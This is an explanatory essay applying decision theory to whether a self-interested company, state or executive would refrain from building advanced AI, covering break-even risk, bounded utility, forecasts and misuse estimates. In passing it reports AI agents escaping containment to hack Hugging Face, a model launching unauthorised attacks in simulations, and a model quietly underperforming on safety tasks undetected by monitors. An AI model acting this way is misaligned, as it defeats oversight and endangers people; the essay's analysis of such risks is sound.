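# Would a rational, self-interested builder refrain from developing advanced AI?

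## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across the full range of cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds them in virtually all of it. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, the four leading American AI companies, are working towards such systems. Decision theory and game theory can help answer whether a company, or anyone else in its position, would do better for itself by holding back. Decision theory studies how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and game theory studies how to choose when the outcome also depends on what others choose.

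The question arises because the people who run these companies say that their work could end in catastrophe. Elon Musk of xAI has put the probability of doom at 10% to 20%, and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, at 10% to 25%, according to Shontell (2026), in *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview*. Some people use "doom" to mean human extinction, as Scribner (2026) explains in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, and others use it to mean the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on making AI systems pursue the ends their makers intend, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, in a post that Shendruk (2026) quotes in *Stop trusting the extinction math*. Shendruk objects that no data support such figures, and that may well be right. But even if the figures are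 poor, the puzzle remains as long as the builders believe something like them and go on building, since "all humans" includes the builders.

One simple explanation is that the builders don't believe their own warnings. A warning that a product is terrifyingly powerful can also advertise it, and Anthropic has a good deal to sell. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that the company leads the race, is preparing to offer its shares to the public and talks of a $30 trillion market. But Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after three years there and at OpenAI, wrote in a post that the fear is earnest and that executives tone it down for the press. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the post. Coxon's account is one person's report of private conversations, though it comes from someone who had just given up the job.

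*AI Boss Makes Terrifying Proclamation* (Forster, 2026) reports that Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wants the world to accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits, but not "really catastrophic risk" such as a serious loss of control. Loss of control means that an AI pursues goals its builder did not intend and nobody can correct it any longer. Altman also concedes that AI could escape human control, according to *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* (Umoh, 2026). Yet OpenAI continues to build it. If Altman means what he says, he might think the chance is very small, or that OpenAI can shrink it along the way. He might also think that the danger would exist whether or not OpenAI took part, or that OpenAI would stop in time. Any of these arguments could fail without the others failing.

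### Who counts as a builder

A builder is a company, a state, or the leader of either, with the ability to develop advanced AI and the freedom not to. These parties' interests differ a good deal.

A company's interests are roughly its revenue, its market value and its continued existence. Martin writes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that Anthropic and OpenAI are both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and that AI stocks fell in the week after their leaders called for a slowdown. A company's losses are also limited, because it is worth nothing after either bankruptcy or the extinction of its customers. If it weighed only its own market value, it would have no more reason to avoid human extinction than to avoid ruin by a competitor, though its shareholders would have more reason to avoid extinction.

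Forster estimates Altman's fortune at $3.3 billion. Another billion would probably do little for a chief executive that rich, whereas an early death would take away nearly everything. But a chief executive can also have private reasons to hurry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) recalls that his father died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it, and that his own early-stage cancer would have been untreatable fifty years ago. Some people also want power, fame and a place in history more than money, and perhaps more than safety.

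A state cares about its security, its economy and its standing among other states. Martin cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure and equipment could make up as much as 2.5% of American GDP next year, so a halt by a few firms would hurt many people outside those firms. Unlike a company, a state can order the companies on its territory to stop.

These interests can conflict in a single decision. Altman told Shontell that he would have no problem defying his investors if he had to pause or stop development. In that case the chief executive would refrain, while the shareholders, considering only their shares, might prefer to build. We therefore need to specify which builder we mean before we can answer whether the builder would refrain.

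### Self-interest, utility, expected value and equilibrium

**Self-interest** means choosing by how things turn out for oneself and for the people and projects one cares about. A father who pays for his daughter's schooling is self-interested in this sense. He would not be if he drew lots among all the children in the city to decide whose schooling to pay for. Even under this broad definition, harm to strangers counts only to the extent that the builder minds it or will suffer for it. A builder is **rational** here if it picks the option that best serves its interests, given what it believes.

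**Utility** is a number that represents how much a chooser wants an outcome, not how much money it brings. To see how it can be measured, suppose a diner likes curry best, soup less and porridge least. We give curry a utility of 1 and porridge a utility of 0, then offer the diner a choice between soup for certain and a ticket that brings curry with probability *p* and porridge otherwise. If the diner is indifferent when *p* is 0.7, soup has a utility of 0.7. The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, but the 0.7 reflects how much risk of porridge the diner will accept for a chance of curry. A builder could be asked the same sort of question, with triumph in place of curry, catastrophe in place of porridge, and life as it is now in place of soup.

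**Expected value** is the sum of each outcome's value multiplied by its probability:

EV = *p*₁*v*₁ + *p*₂*v*₂ + … + *p*ₙ*v*ₙ

Suppose a driver can pay $5 at a parking meter or risk a $60 fine. If a warden comes by one time in ten, not paying costs $6 on average (0.1 × $60), so the driver should pay. If the warden comes by one time in twenty, not paying costs $3 on average, so a driver who cares only about money won't pay. When the stakes are as large as life and death, the values in the formula have to be utilities, because dollar amounts no longer reflect how much people want each outcome.

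Expected value also shows why a frightening percentage isn't enough to decide whether a risk is worth taking. *马斯克最新访谈*, by the Chinese journalist 赵, reports an interview in which the editor of *The Economist* asked Musk whether he would board a rocket with a 10% to 20% chance of exploding and killing him. Musk said yes. Whether that is rash or sensible depends on where the rocket is going and what awaits those who stay behind. The comparison fails in one important way, because someone who declines to build AI, unlike someone who declines the rocket ride, may still be killed by an AI that somebody else builds.

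*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) rejects this framing of AI as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. Amodei argues that the risk depends on how carefully people train, test and guard their systems, so the question is how to build as well as whether to. He is surely right that the probability isn't fixed, which changes the builder's calculation but doesn't make it unnecessary. A builder can first work out the safest way of building that it could really carry through with competitors close behind, and then compare that with not building. Some risk will remain if it builds, since Amodei himself grants that nobody can bring it to zero.

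When more than one player is choosing, an **equilibrium** is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. At a concert where the whole audience is standing, anyone who sits down sees only backs, so everyone stays standing. This is an equilibrium even though everyone would prefer that they all sat, since they would see just as well and could rest their legs. Martin thinks that AI companies see themselves in a similar situation, a kind of prisoner's dilemma in which each does better by continuing to develop AI whatever the others do, though all would prefer that everyone held back.

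### Three questions that people run together

In public arguments about advanced AI, people often conflate three questions: whether building it is good for the world, whether building it is good for the builder, and whether the builder could stop if it wanted to.

Amodei's claim that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years concerns the good of the world, while the $30 trillion market Karpf brings up concerns what the company stands to gain. The builder's interests can differ sharply from the world's. In *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*, Scribner (2026) describes two ways Altman has said AI could go very badly: people lose control of it, or it concentrates enormous power in one person, company or country. That concentration of power would be a disaster for nearly everyone, but it might be the best result available for whoever ended up holding the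 power, and a purely self-interested builder would count it as a gain.

The divergence can also go in the opposite direction. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue, or part of its lead, to stay true to its mission. If so, the company made a sacrifice that largely benefited other people, though he adds that a reputation for responsible conduct attracts recruits, which must make up for some of the loss.

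Extinction would harm both the builder and the rest of the world, but the world would lose far more. It would lose billions of lives and every later generation, while a self-interested builder would lose its own life and whatever else it cares about. The builder could therefore rationally accept a risk that would be absurd given what the world would lose. An argument that AI is too dangerous for humanity is not enough to show that it is too dangerous for the builder.

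Whether the builder could stop is a question of fact, but claims that he can't stop "it" are usually unclear about whether "it" means all AI development or only his own. Musk told *The Economist* that AI seems unstoppable and that he could not stop it even if he wanted to. He surely can't stop all AI development, but his remark leaves open whether he could stop his own company's work. Even if AI will arrive regardless, that alone doesn't settle what he should do. That also depends on whether what he gains by taking part, such as a say in how AI turns out, is worth the danger his participation adds.

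Amodei raises several of these questions at once in the November essay when he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Whether a halt is feasible depends on what anyone could bring about, while his case that it is undesirable rests on AI's benefits, the danger of authoritarian states getting there first, and his belief that safe AI is possible, which are mostly reasons about the world. He then says that Anthropic would stop if it ceased to believe that safe building was possible, which implies that the company, at least, could stop. According to Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman likewise holds that safety, not business pressure, must set OpenAI's pace. Neither man's sincerity can settle whether he could carry out a halt against opposition from investors, staff and perhaps a government.

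### "Never" and "not yet"

A builder abstains if it does not develop advanced AI, whether permanently, until a safety condition holds, or for as long as others also hold back. Many arguments against abstaining work only against abstaining permanently. For example, Martin describes a "collective fatalism" in the industry, the belief that if the technology can be invented, somebody eventually will invent it, so an indefinite pause is impractical. Even if that is true, it is not an objection to waiting two years.

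A builder that never develops advanced AI gives up everything the AI could have brought it. A builder that waits gives up what AI would have brought in the meantime, and perhaps its place at the front, but it may learn something. How much it can learn depends on when it waits. Amodei thinks the pause some people proposed in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the day were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers of strong ones. He now believes an extra year or two of study, before models reach critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the risk.

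Amodei proposes building more slowly while training continues, which is not abstaining in any of the senses above. Readers can easily miss this distinction when newspapers report that AI leaders want to "slow down".

### Where matters stand in December 2026

AI is surpassing people in one domain after another and doing a growing share of the work of building its successors. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimates that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it used to, and guesses that AI accounts for some 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the group's forecasts to earlier dates, largely because of that evidence. They all expect that, unless someone deliberately slows AI development, at some point in 2027 a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers.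 Less than three months earlier, the member of the group who expected such AI researchers soonest gave only a 50% chance that they would arrive before 2029. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. AI developers have already lost control once, in a limited way. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of a contained environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had asked them to. In September, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI publicly supported a slower pace of AI development.

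### The steps of the analysis

A builder that wanted to settle the matter for itself could proceed in this order:

1. List the options and their outcomes, and find the break-even risk, which is the probability of catastrophe at which building and abstaining have equal expected value.
2. Estimate the actual chances of failure, of loss of control and of misuse (deliberate harm that people do with the AI), and set them beside the break-even figure.
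3. Work out how the answer changes for a person who above all wants a longer life and hopes that AI will provide it.
4. Put a value on being first.
5. Ask what stopping alone achieves when others may carry on.
6. Consider two builders who would both rather stop, and what keeps each of them going.
7. Find the conditions under which rational builders race even though they see the danger.
8. See whether a promise to hold back only if others do can change the result.
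9. Check whether real builders reason in the way that all of this assumes.
10. Say when a rational builder should abstain.

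## Listing the options and outcomes and finding the break-even risk

A builder can build now, build later or abstain. A decision tree lays such a choice out as branches. At some forks the builder picks the branch, and at others the outcome depends on things it can't fully control. In words, the tree looks like this:

- Build now. One of four outcomes follows: technical failure, misuse, loss of control or controlled success.
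- Build later. The builder waits, pays whatever the wait costs, learns what it can, and then chooses again between building and abstaining. If it builds, the same four outcomes are possible, but their probabilities may have changed.
- Abstain. The builder keeps what it has and takes its chances in a world without its AI, where a rival may build one anyway.

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, draw a tree of the forks that come after the choice. The forks are whether AI that beats people at all economically valuable work arrives, whether it takes over the important decisions, whether its goals fit human flourishing and, if they do, whether it can correct them when circumstances change. If the odds are even at every fork, there is a one in eight chance that the AI arrives, takes over and has bad goals from the start, and a one in sixteen chance that it takes over with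 good goals but fails to correct them later. Together, these make about a 19% chance of disaster.

A builder can't decide from the chance of disaster alone, however. With even odds everywhere, the chance of great abundance under a well-behaved AI is only about 6%. Another of Growiec and Prettner's illustrative sets of numbers gives a 15% chance of disaster and a 65% chance of abundance. Someone who knew only that the danger was "15% to 20%" could not tell these two gambles apart, though the second is far more attractive.

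### What the builder gains or loses

Technical failure means the AI doesn't do what its builder hoped and does little harm. The builder loses the money and years it spent. A rich state could easily absorb the loss, but a company that had borrowed heavily could go bankrupt.

Customers, thieves, insiders or governments can misuse the AI. The builder may then face lawsuits, lose its customers or have its government take over the project. The people who run the company can also catch a plague that someone designs with the AI.

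Under loss of control, the builder could lose anything from its business to the lives of everyone in it. Growiec and Prettner stress that the AI needn't be hostile for this to happen. An AI that kept acquiring energy to pursue its own goals would sooner or later take the energy that people need to live. The loss could also come years later, because an AI whose goals seem fine at first may resist correction when a fault in them appears.

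Controlled success means the AI works and cooperates with people as its builder intended. A company gains revenue and market value, a state gains wealth and security, and a chief executive gains a larger fortune, a place in history and perhaps better medicine.

One future can contain several of these outcomes. For example, an AI might earn its builder a great deal for five years and then escape. Since the probabilities have to add up to 100%, the builder should count each future once, under its worst outcome, and subtract any gains from the loss.

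### The break-even risk

Suppose for simplicity that building can end in only two ways, success or catastrophe. Let *S* be the value of success to the builder, *C* the value of catastrophe, *A* the value of abstaining and *p* the probability of catastrophe. Then

EV(build) = (1 − *p*)*S* + *pC*

The break-even risk, *p*\*, is the probability at which this equals *A*. Solving for it gives

*p*\* = (*S* − *A*) / (*S* − *C*)

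The numerator is how much better success is for the builder than abstaining, and the denominator is how much better success is than catastrophe. If the actual risk is below *p*\*, building has the higher expected value, and if it is above, abstaining does. The formula is a ratio of differences between values, so the choice of zero and units doesn't affect it.

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to save five minutes by jumping an opening drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. A passenger with forty years left has about four million five-minute stretches ahead. If all are worth the same, the passenger's break-even risk is about one in four million, so the 1% risk is about 40,000 times too high. Almost no risk is worth taking here because *S* is barely higher than *A*.

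The break-even risk depends just as much on the value of abstaining. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) asks whether the reader would play Russian roulette for a million dollars, with one bullet in six chambers. Most people would refuse, but someone who was broke and had an illness they couldn't afford to cure might accept. With invented numbers, let death be worth 0 and life with the million be worth 1. A comfortable person who values their current life at 0.95 has a break-even risk of 5%, well below the gun's 17% risk. A sick and penniless person who values theirs at 0.6 has a break-even risk of 40% and should play.

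A company and its chief executive can have different break-even risks. Suppose a company is worth $1 trillion and would be worth $5 trillion after a success and nothing after a catastrophe. If it cares only about its expected market value, its break-even risk is (5 − 1) / (5 − 0), or 80%. Its chief executive might have a break-even risk of 5%, because they already live very well. A project with a 20% chance of killing everyone would then be well worth the risk for the company but far too risky for its chief executive. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies a similar threshold to states, though it also depends on what the rival state does.

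Some people state their break-even risk directly. Häggström reports that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls it a "Faust parameter" and puts his own at 2%. If success is worth 1 and abstaining 0, a break-even risk of 2% means catastrophe is worth −49. But Aaronson was judging whether AI development as a whole should go ahead, and a self-interested builder could reach a very different figure.

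### A worked example with four outcomes

In this example, which uses invented numbers, abstaining is worth 0 and controlled success is worth 1. *L* is how bad loss of control would be for the builder, relative to how good success would be.

| Outcome | Probability | Value to the builder | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical failure | 10% | −0.1 | −0.01 |
| Misuse | 10% | −1 | −0.1 |
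| Loss of control | 10% | −*L* | −0.1*L* |
| Controlled success | 70% | +1 | +0.7 |

The last column adds up to 0.59 − 0.1*L*. Building is therefore worthwhile only if *L* is below 5.9, meaning that loss of control is less than 5.9 times as bad as success is good. If success and loss of control were the only two outcomes, a builder with an *L* of 5.9 could accept a 14.5% risk of catastrophe. Here the builder can accept only 10%, because technical failure and misuse also reduce the expected gain.

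We can find out which inputs determine the answer by changing one at a time and seeing how far the limit on *L* moves. When we change the probability of loss of control, we change the probability of success by the same amount in the opposite direction.

| Change to the example | Building pays if *L* is below |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Technical failure costs 1 instead of 0.1 | 5.0 |
| Misuse costs nothing | 6.9 |
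| Misuse costs 3 | 3.9 |
| Success is worth 0.5 | 2.4 |
| Success is worth 2 | 12.9 |
| Abstaining is worth −0.5 | 10.9 |
| Abstaining is worth +0.5 | 0.9 |
| Loss of control has a probability of 20% | 2.45 |
| Loss of control has a probability of 5% | 12.8 |
| Loss of control has a probability of 1% | 68 |

Making technical failure ten times as bad only lowers the limit from 5.9 to 5.0. The decision depends much more on *L*, the value of success, the value of abstaining and the probability of loss of control. Two builders who agree on every probability could still rationally disagree about building if one has an *L* of 3 and the other an *L* of 30.

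The builder could also wait and build later. Suppose that waiting cuts the probability of loss of control to 5%, raises that of success to 75%, and makes success worth 0.9 instead of 1 because it comes later. The expected value of building later is then 0.565 − 0.05*L*. This is better than never building if *L* is below 11.3, and better than building now if *L* is above 0.5. A builder with an *L* of 4 who compared only "now" with "never" would build now, even though waiting is better than either. Waiting is probably worth somewhat more than this calculation suggests, because a builder who learns bad news in the meantime can still decide not to build. It is worth less if a rival may build advanced AI first.

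### Common mistakes

Abstaining also carries risk, so the 0 in the example is only a reference point. Baum asks what we should do if AGI had a 50% chance of killing everyone, but humanity had a 60% chance of dying out from something else without it. If survival is all that counts, and a successful AGI would remove the other dangers, the break-even risk is 60% and launching the AGI is the better bet. A self-interested builder also has to consider when those dangers would occur. Nuclear war next year threatens the builder, but an extinction three centuries from now would affect only the future of projects it hopes will outlast it. Many of the dangers that might justify the gamble for humanity therefore matter much less to the builder.

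Another mistake is to treat misuse as a problem only for other people. Some of the harm comes back to the builder through courts, customers and governments, and the worst kinds of misuse would harm it along with everyone else. If misuse in the example were as bad for the builder as loss of control, building would be the better choice only if *L* were below 3.45. Others do bear part of the harm, though, and Bengio, in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, describes AI risks as an externality, a harm that falls on everyone and that a company can therefore find it profitable to ignore, as fossil fuel companies did with the climate.

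Builders can also make the opposite error and count benefits to the world as benefits to themselves. Baum describes an AGI that is equally likely to kill everyone or to double the human population at the same quality of life. For someone who cares only about the expected number of people, this gamble breaks even. A self-interested builder gains almost nothing from eight billion extra strangers and has an even chance of dying, so its break-even risk is close to zero. A cure for cancer counts for the builder only to the extent that the builder can sell it or that the builder, or someone it cares about, might need it. If half of the +1 for success in the example really went to strangers, the limit on *L* would fall from 5.9 to 2.4.

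A builder can also go wrong by applying its break-even risk to one release at a time. Häggström points out that if a 2% risk is acceptable for one model, it would presumably be acceptable for the next model and for competitors' models. After 35 releases at 2% each, the chance that no catastrophe has happened is slightly below one half. The builder should compare its break-even risk with the risk of the whole programme it is starting.

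### When the prize or the loss has no limit

There is good reason to distrust arguments that one outcome is so extreme that no calculation is necessary, because arguments of this form can lead to opposite conclusions. If extinction is infinitely bad, even a one-in-a-billion risk of it rules out building, but the same reasoning seems to make building compulsory if there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that success will bring endless life or unlimited wealth.

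In the break-even formula, *p*\* approaches 100% as *S* grows without limit and zero as *C* falls without limit. If both happen at once, the result depends on which moves faster. If abstaining is worth 0, success *n* and catastrophe −*n*, the break-even risk is one half, however large *n* becomes. If catastrophe is worth −*n*² instead, the break-even risk shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Calling the outcomes "infinitely good" and "infinitely bad" doesn't specify which case applies, and infinity minus infinity is undefined.

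Even a single infinite prize makes the calculation useless. Pascal's wager is the argument that you should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward outweighs anything finite that a believer gives up. *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (Hájek, 2003) shows that this conclusion doesn't follow even if Pascal's premises are granted. If you toss a coin and set out to believe only if it lands heads, the toss has the same expected value as belief, because half of infinity is still infinity. Going out for a beer also has the same expected value, since you might end up believing anyway. An infinite prize from AI would have the same effect, because a builder that abstains today might change its mind later or receive the prize from somebody else's AI. Abstaining would therefore have infinite expected value too.

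The trouble can arise even if every prize is finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* describes a game in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The player wins $2 if heads comes up on the first toss, $4 if on the second, $8 if on the third, and so on. Each of the infinitely many possible prizes adds $1 to the expected value (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on), so the expected value is infinite. Yet three players in four win $4 or less, and hardly anybody would pay a million dollars to play.

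The usual fix is to set an upper and a lower limit on utility. The mathematician Cramer proposed an upper limit in 1728, arguing that a sensible person has no more use for twenty million coins than for ten million. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example in which the prizes are tablespoons of chocolate ice cream and the player can't enjoy more than 32 of them. The first five prizes still add 1 each to the expected value, but the later ones add ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on, so the total is 6.

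The way we measure utility also gives a reason for the ceiling. In the last section, the soup got its number from the ticket that the diner would exchange for it. If curry were infinitely good, the diner would prefer any ticket with even the slightest chance of curry to a guaranteed bowl of soup, and would prefer the soup to a ticket with no chance of curry. No ticket would be exactly as good as the soup, so the soup would have no number. The standard theory assumes that there is always a ticket exactly as good as the outcome being measured. This rules out infinitely good outcomes and, once the options include gambles like the coin game, finite values that rise without limit. Someone who thinks that a prize could be limitless may reject the assumption, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but they then need another account of what the numbers mean.

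A limit also suits a self-interested builder because the builder has only one life and cares about a finite number of people and projects. Except in outcomes worse than death, it can lose no more than these. A person can also enjoy only so much in a day, though someone who hopes that AI will make life vastly longer may have a much higher limit.

Growiec and Prettner's calculations show how much difference a ceiling on utility makes. They consider a benevolent planner who discounts the future at 3% a year and can either keep economic growth at 1.75% a year or raise it to 30% by accepting some risk of immediate extinction. The coefficient of relative risk aversion determines how quickly additional consumption loses its value, and utility has a ceiling only if this coefficient is above 1.

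| Risk aversion | Ceiling on utility? | Break-even risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | No | Any risk short of certainty |
| 1 | No | 45% |
| 1.5 | Yes | 0.28% |
| 2 | Yes | About 0.001% |

With risk aversion of 0.7, the planner expects infinite value from building and only finite value from holding back, so it accepts a 99% chance of extinction. If the planner is also extremely patient, both options have infinite value and the calculation can't show which is better.

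The figures in the last two rows are tiny partly because of the ceiling and partly because they imply that people today already consume about 47,000 times the minimum they need to survive. At that level, people are so near the ceiling that faster growth can add almost nothing. The multiple seems far too high, since a person who lives on $100 a day has only fifty times as much as someone who barely survives on $2. With today's consumption at fifty times the minimum, the same formulas give a break-even risk of 8.8% for risk aversion of 1.5 and 1.1% for risk aversion of 2. A ceiling limits the risk that a larger prize can justify, but the limit depends on how close to the ceiling the builder already is, and a billionaire is presumably much closer than most people. However, Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders and chief executives with an unusual tolerance for risk will probably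 make the real decision.

Limiting utility also has a drawback. Beckstead and Thomas (2021), in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, prove that every theory of how to value gambles has at least one of three unattractive features. It may be reckless, and give up a sure thing, however good, for a tiny chance of something enormous. It may be timid, and pass up an arbitrarily large gain to prevent a tiny increase in risk. Or it may allow that A is better than B and B better than C without A being better than C. Bounded utility leads to timidity. For a self-interested builder, timidity seems the least bad of these, because one person probably could not enjoy an arbitrarily large gain. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) argues, more radically, that people may reasonably set decision theory aside when it gives bad results with huge values.

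A builder deciding about AI probably needn't go that far, since its problem doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Bengio makes this point against people who dismiss worries about AI as another Pascal's wager. In a December 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 5% chance of extinction-level harm, which is far too large to ignore, and a loss can be unacceptable without being infinite. In the worked example, a 10% chance of a loss six times as large as the gain is enough to make abstaining the better choice.

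## Estimating the chances of failure, misuse and loss of control

To use a break-even risk, a builder needs an estimate of the actual risk to compare it with. Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the builder has no past cases to count and must rely on forecasts, tests of current models, other people's judgements and what it knows about its own project. This evidence is fairly good for some parts of the problem and poor for others.

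### Technical failure

The chance of technical failure depends on when advanced AI becomes possible and how long the builder can fund the attempt. If the forecast by Lifland and colleagues is right, a company with enough money to last until the end of 2027 has a 35% to 65% chance of running out before AI can beat top experts at virtually everything, even if its engineers make no mistakes. That chance is much smaller for a state or a company with ten years of funding.

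Such forecasts change quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) considered when an AI company would rather lay off all its human programmers than stop using AI for programming. Kokotajlo's median date moved from late 2029 to mid 2028 in three months. The group's record is also mixed. In 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence during 2027. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to 75%. But by November the group calculated that AI was speeding up AI research by as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. That calculation depends on METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up, and METR would not be surprised if the true factor were anywhere from 1.3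 to 3.

People who expect a longer wait have a reasonable argument. Many forecasts extrapolate the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead concede in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that nobody knows what length would amount to fully automated programming, or whether any finite length would. AI could therefore keep improving on this measure for years without replacing programmers. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Carlsmith gave a 35% chance that by 2070 it would still not be feasible to build AI that makes plans, understands its situation and outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power. Progress since then makes such a long wait look unlikely, though Mowshowitz finds in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026) that many people still doubt the very short forecasts.

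The builder's decision isn't very sensitive to the probability of technical failure. If we raise that probability from 10% to 55% in the last section's worked example and halve the other three, the limit on *L* falls only from 5.9 to 4.9. The change is small because the builder loses little if the project fails, and failure removes the danger as well as the prize.

The date matters more for safety, because the sooner advanced AI arrives, the less time there is to learn how to control it. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within six to twelve months and wants developers to pause until their control methods and security are much better.

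### Misuse

To do serious harm with an AI, a person needs a capable model, a way past its safeguards, and the will to do it. There is good evidence about capability, at least for hacking. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and tests whether AI models can break into them. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to get all the way through a small, weakly defended network, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

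In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests on a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 runs that finished. The median break-in by GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the network.

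Twelve successes in a row don't prove that the model always succeeds, since a model with an 80% success rate would also succeed twelve times in a row about 7% of the time. The conditions also favoured the attacker. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that no security team was watching, that a setup error gave the model a head start, and that the model's safeguards were off. In a separate test on real software and hardware, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for the previous model, but none in the top category. These models could probably break into many ordinary companies, but not every target. Such findings soon go out of date. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that AISI's estimate of the doubling time for AI's hacking ability fell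 from eight months to 4.7, and that newer models then beat the faster projection.

The builder can keep safeguards on the model it sells, but a thief or a rogue employee could remove them. The builder also can't expect to be the only one with the capability for long. Anyone can download an open-weight model, run it privately and strip out its safeguards, and its maker can never recall it. In the summer of 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best of these models 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. For general ability, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months. Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that the leading open-weight model was 93 days behind on 3 December.

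If the hacking lag also holds for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, anyone will be able to download a model that hacks equally well between March and June 2027. AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the recent jumps in capability. Raschka's figure compares only public models, so a company that delays releasing its best model has a longer lead than the figure suggests.

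A builder could estimate the risk of being ruined by misuse by multiplying the chances of each step that leads to it. As an invented example, suppose there is a 30% chance that criminals steal the model or defeat its safeguards within two years, a 50% chance that they then attempt an attack that would ruin the builder, and a 40% chance that the attempt succeeds. The risk is then 6%.

Only part of this risk is a reason to abstain, because some of the harm could happen anyway. If criminals could download an equally capable model after four months, and attacks were equally likely throughout the two years, only a sixth of the 6% would depend on the builder's choice. That share would be larger if open-weight developers learn from the leader and would progress more slowly without it. The discount applies only to harm that would reach the builder whoever made the model, such as a plague or the collapse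 of the power grid. It doesn't apply to lawsuits, because victims can sue the builder only over its own model.

### Surveys and stated probabilities of catastrophe

Many people start with expert opinion when they estimate the chance of losing control of AI. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues in which many machine learning researchers saw a more than 10% chance that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe. The survey, from late 2023, covered 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction.

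The wording of the question affected the answers. The 5% median mentioned in the last section was for a question about AI causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Other respondents got a question about the same outcome happening because people could not control AI, and their median was 10%. But failing to control AI is only one way AI could cause that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Many respondents probably didn't have a settled probability in mind. Skill at building AI also doesn't make someone good at forecasting its effects, and the respondents answered nearly three years before the Hugging Face incident.

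The figures from people inside the companies are hard to combine because Hubinger's covers only human extinction, while Musk's and Amodei's may include people losing control over society. A chief executive who mainly wants to stay alive should care a lot about this difference. These people see the strongest models first, so their opinions deserve some weight, but none has published a calculation that outsiders could check.

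### How current models behave

Tests of current models offer more direct evidence. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model, when asked only to complete a simulated cybersecurity evaluation, carried out unauthorised attacks more often than two earlier models did. In *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, Kovacs (2026) reports that OpenAI also found that the model quietly underperformed on safety research tasks and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

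Bayes' rule shows how much such findings should change an estimate. Suppose a builder starts with a 10% probability that its project will end in loss of control, and thinks behaviour like this is twice as likely if the project is heading for loss of control as if it isn't. Its estimate should then rise to about 18% (0.1 × 2 / (0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 1)). A builder who thinks that early models misbehave about equally often in either case should hardly change its estimate.

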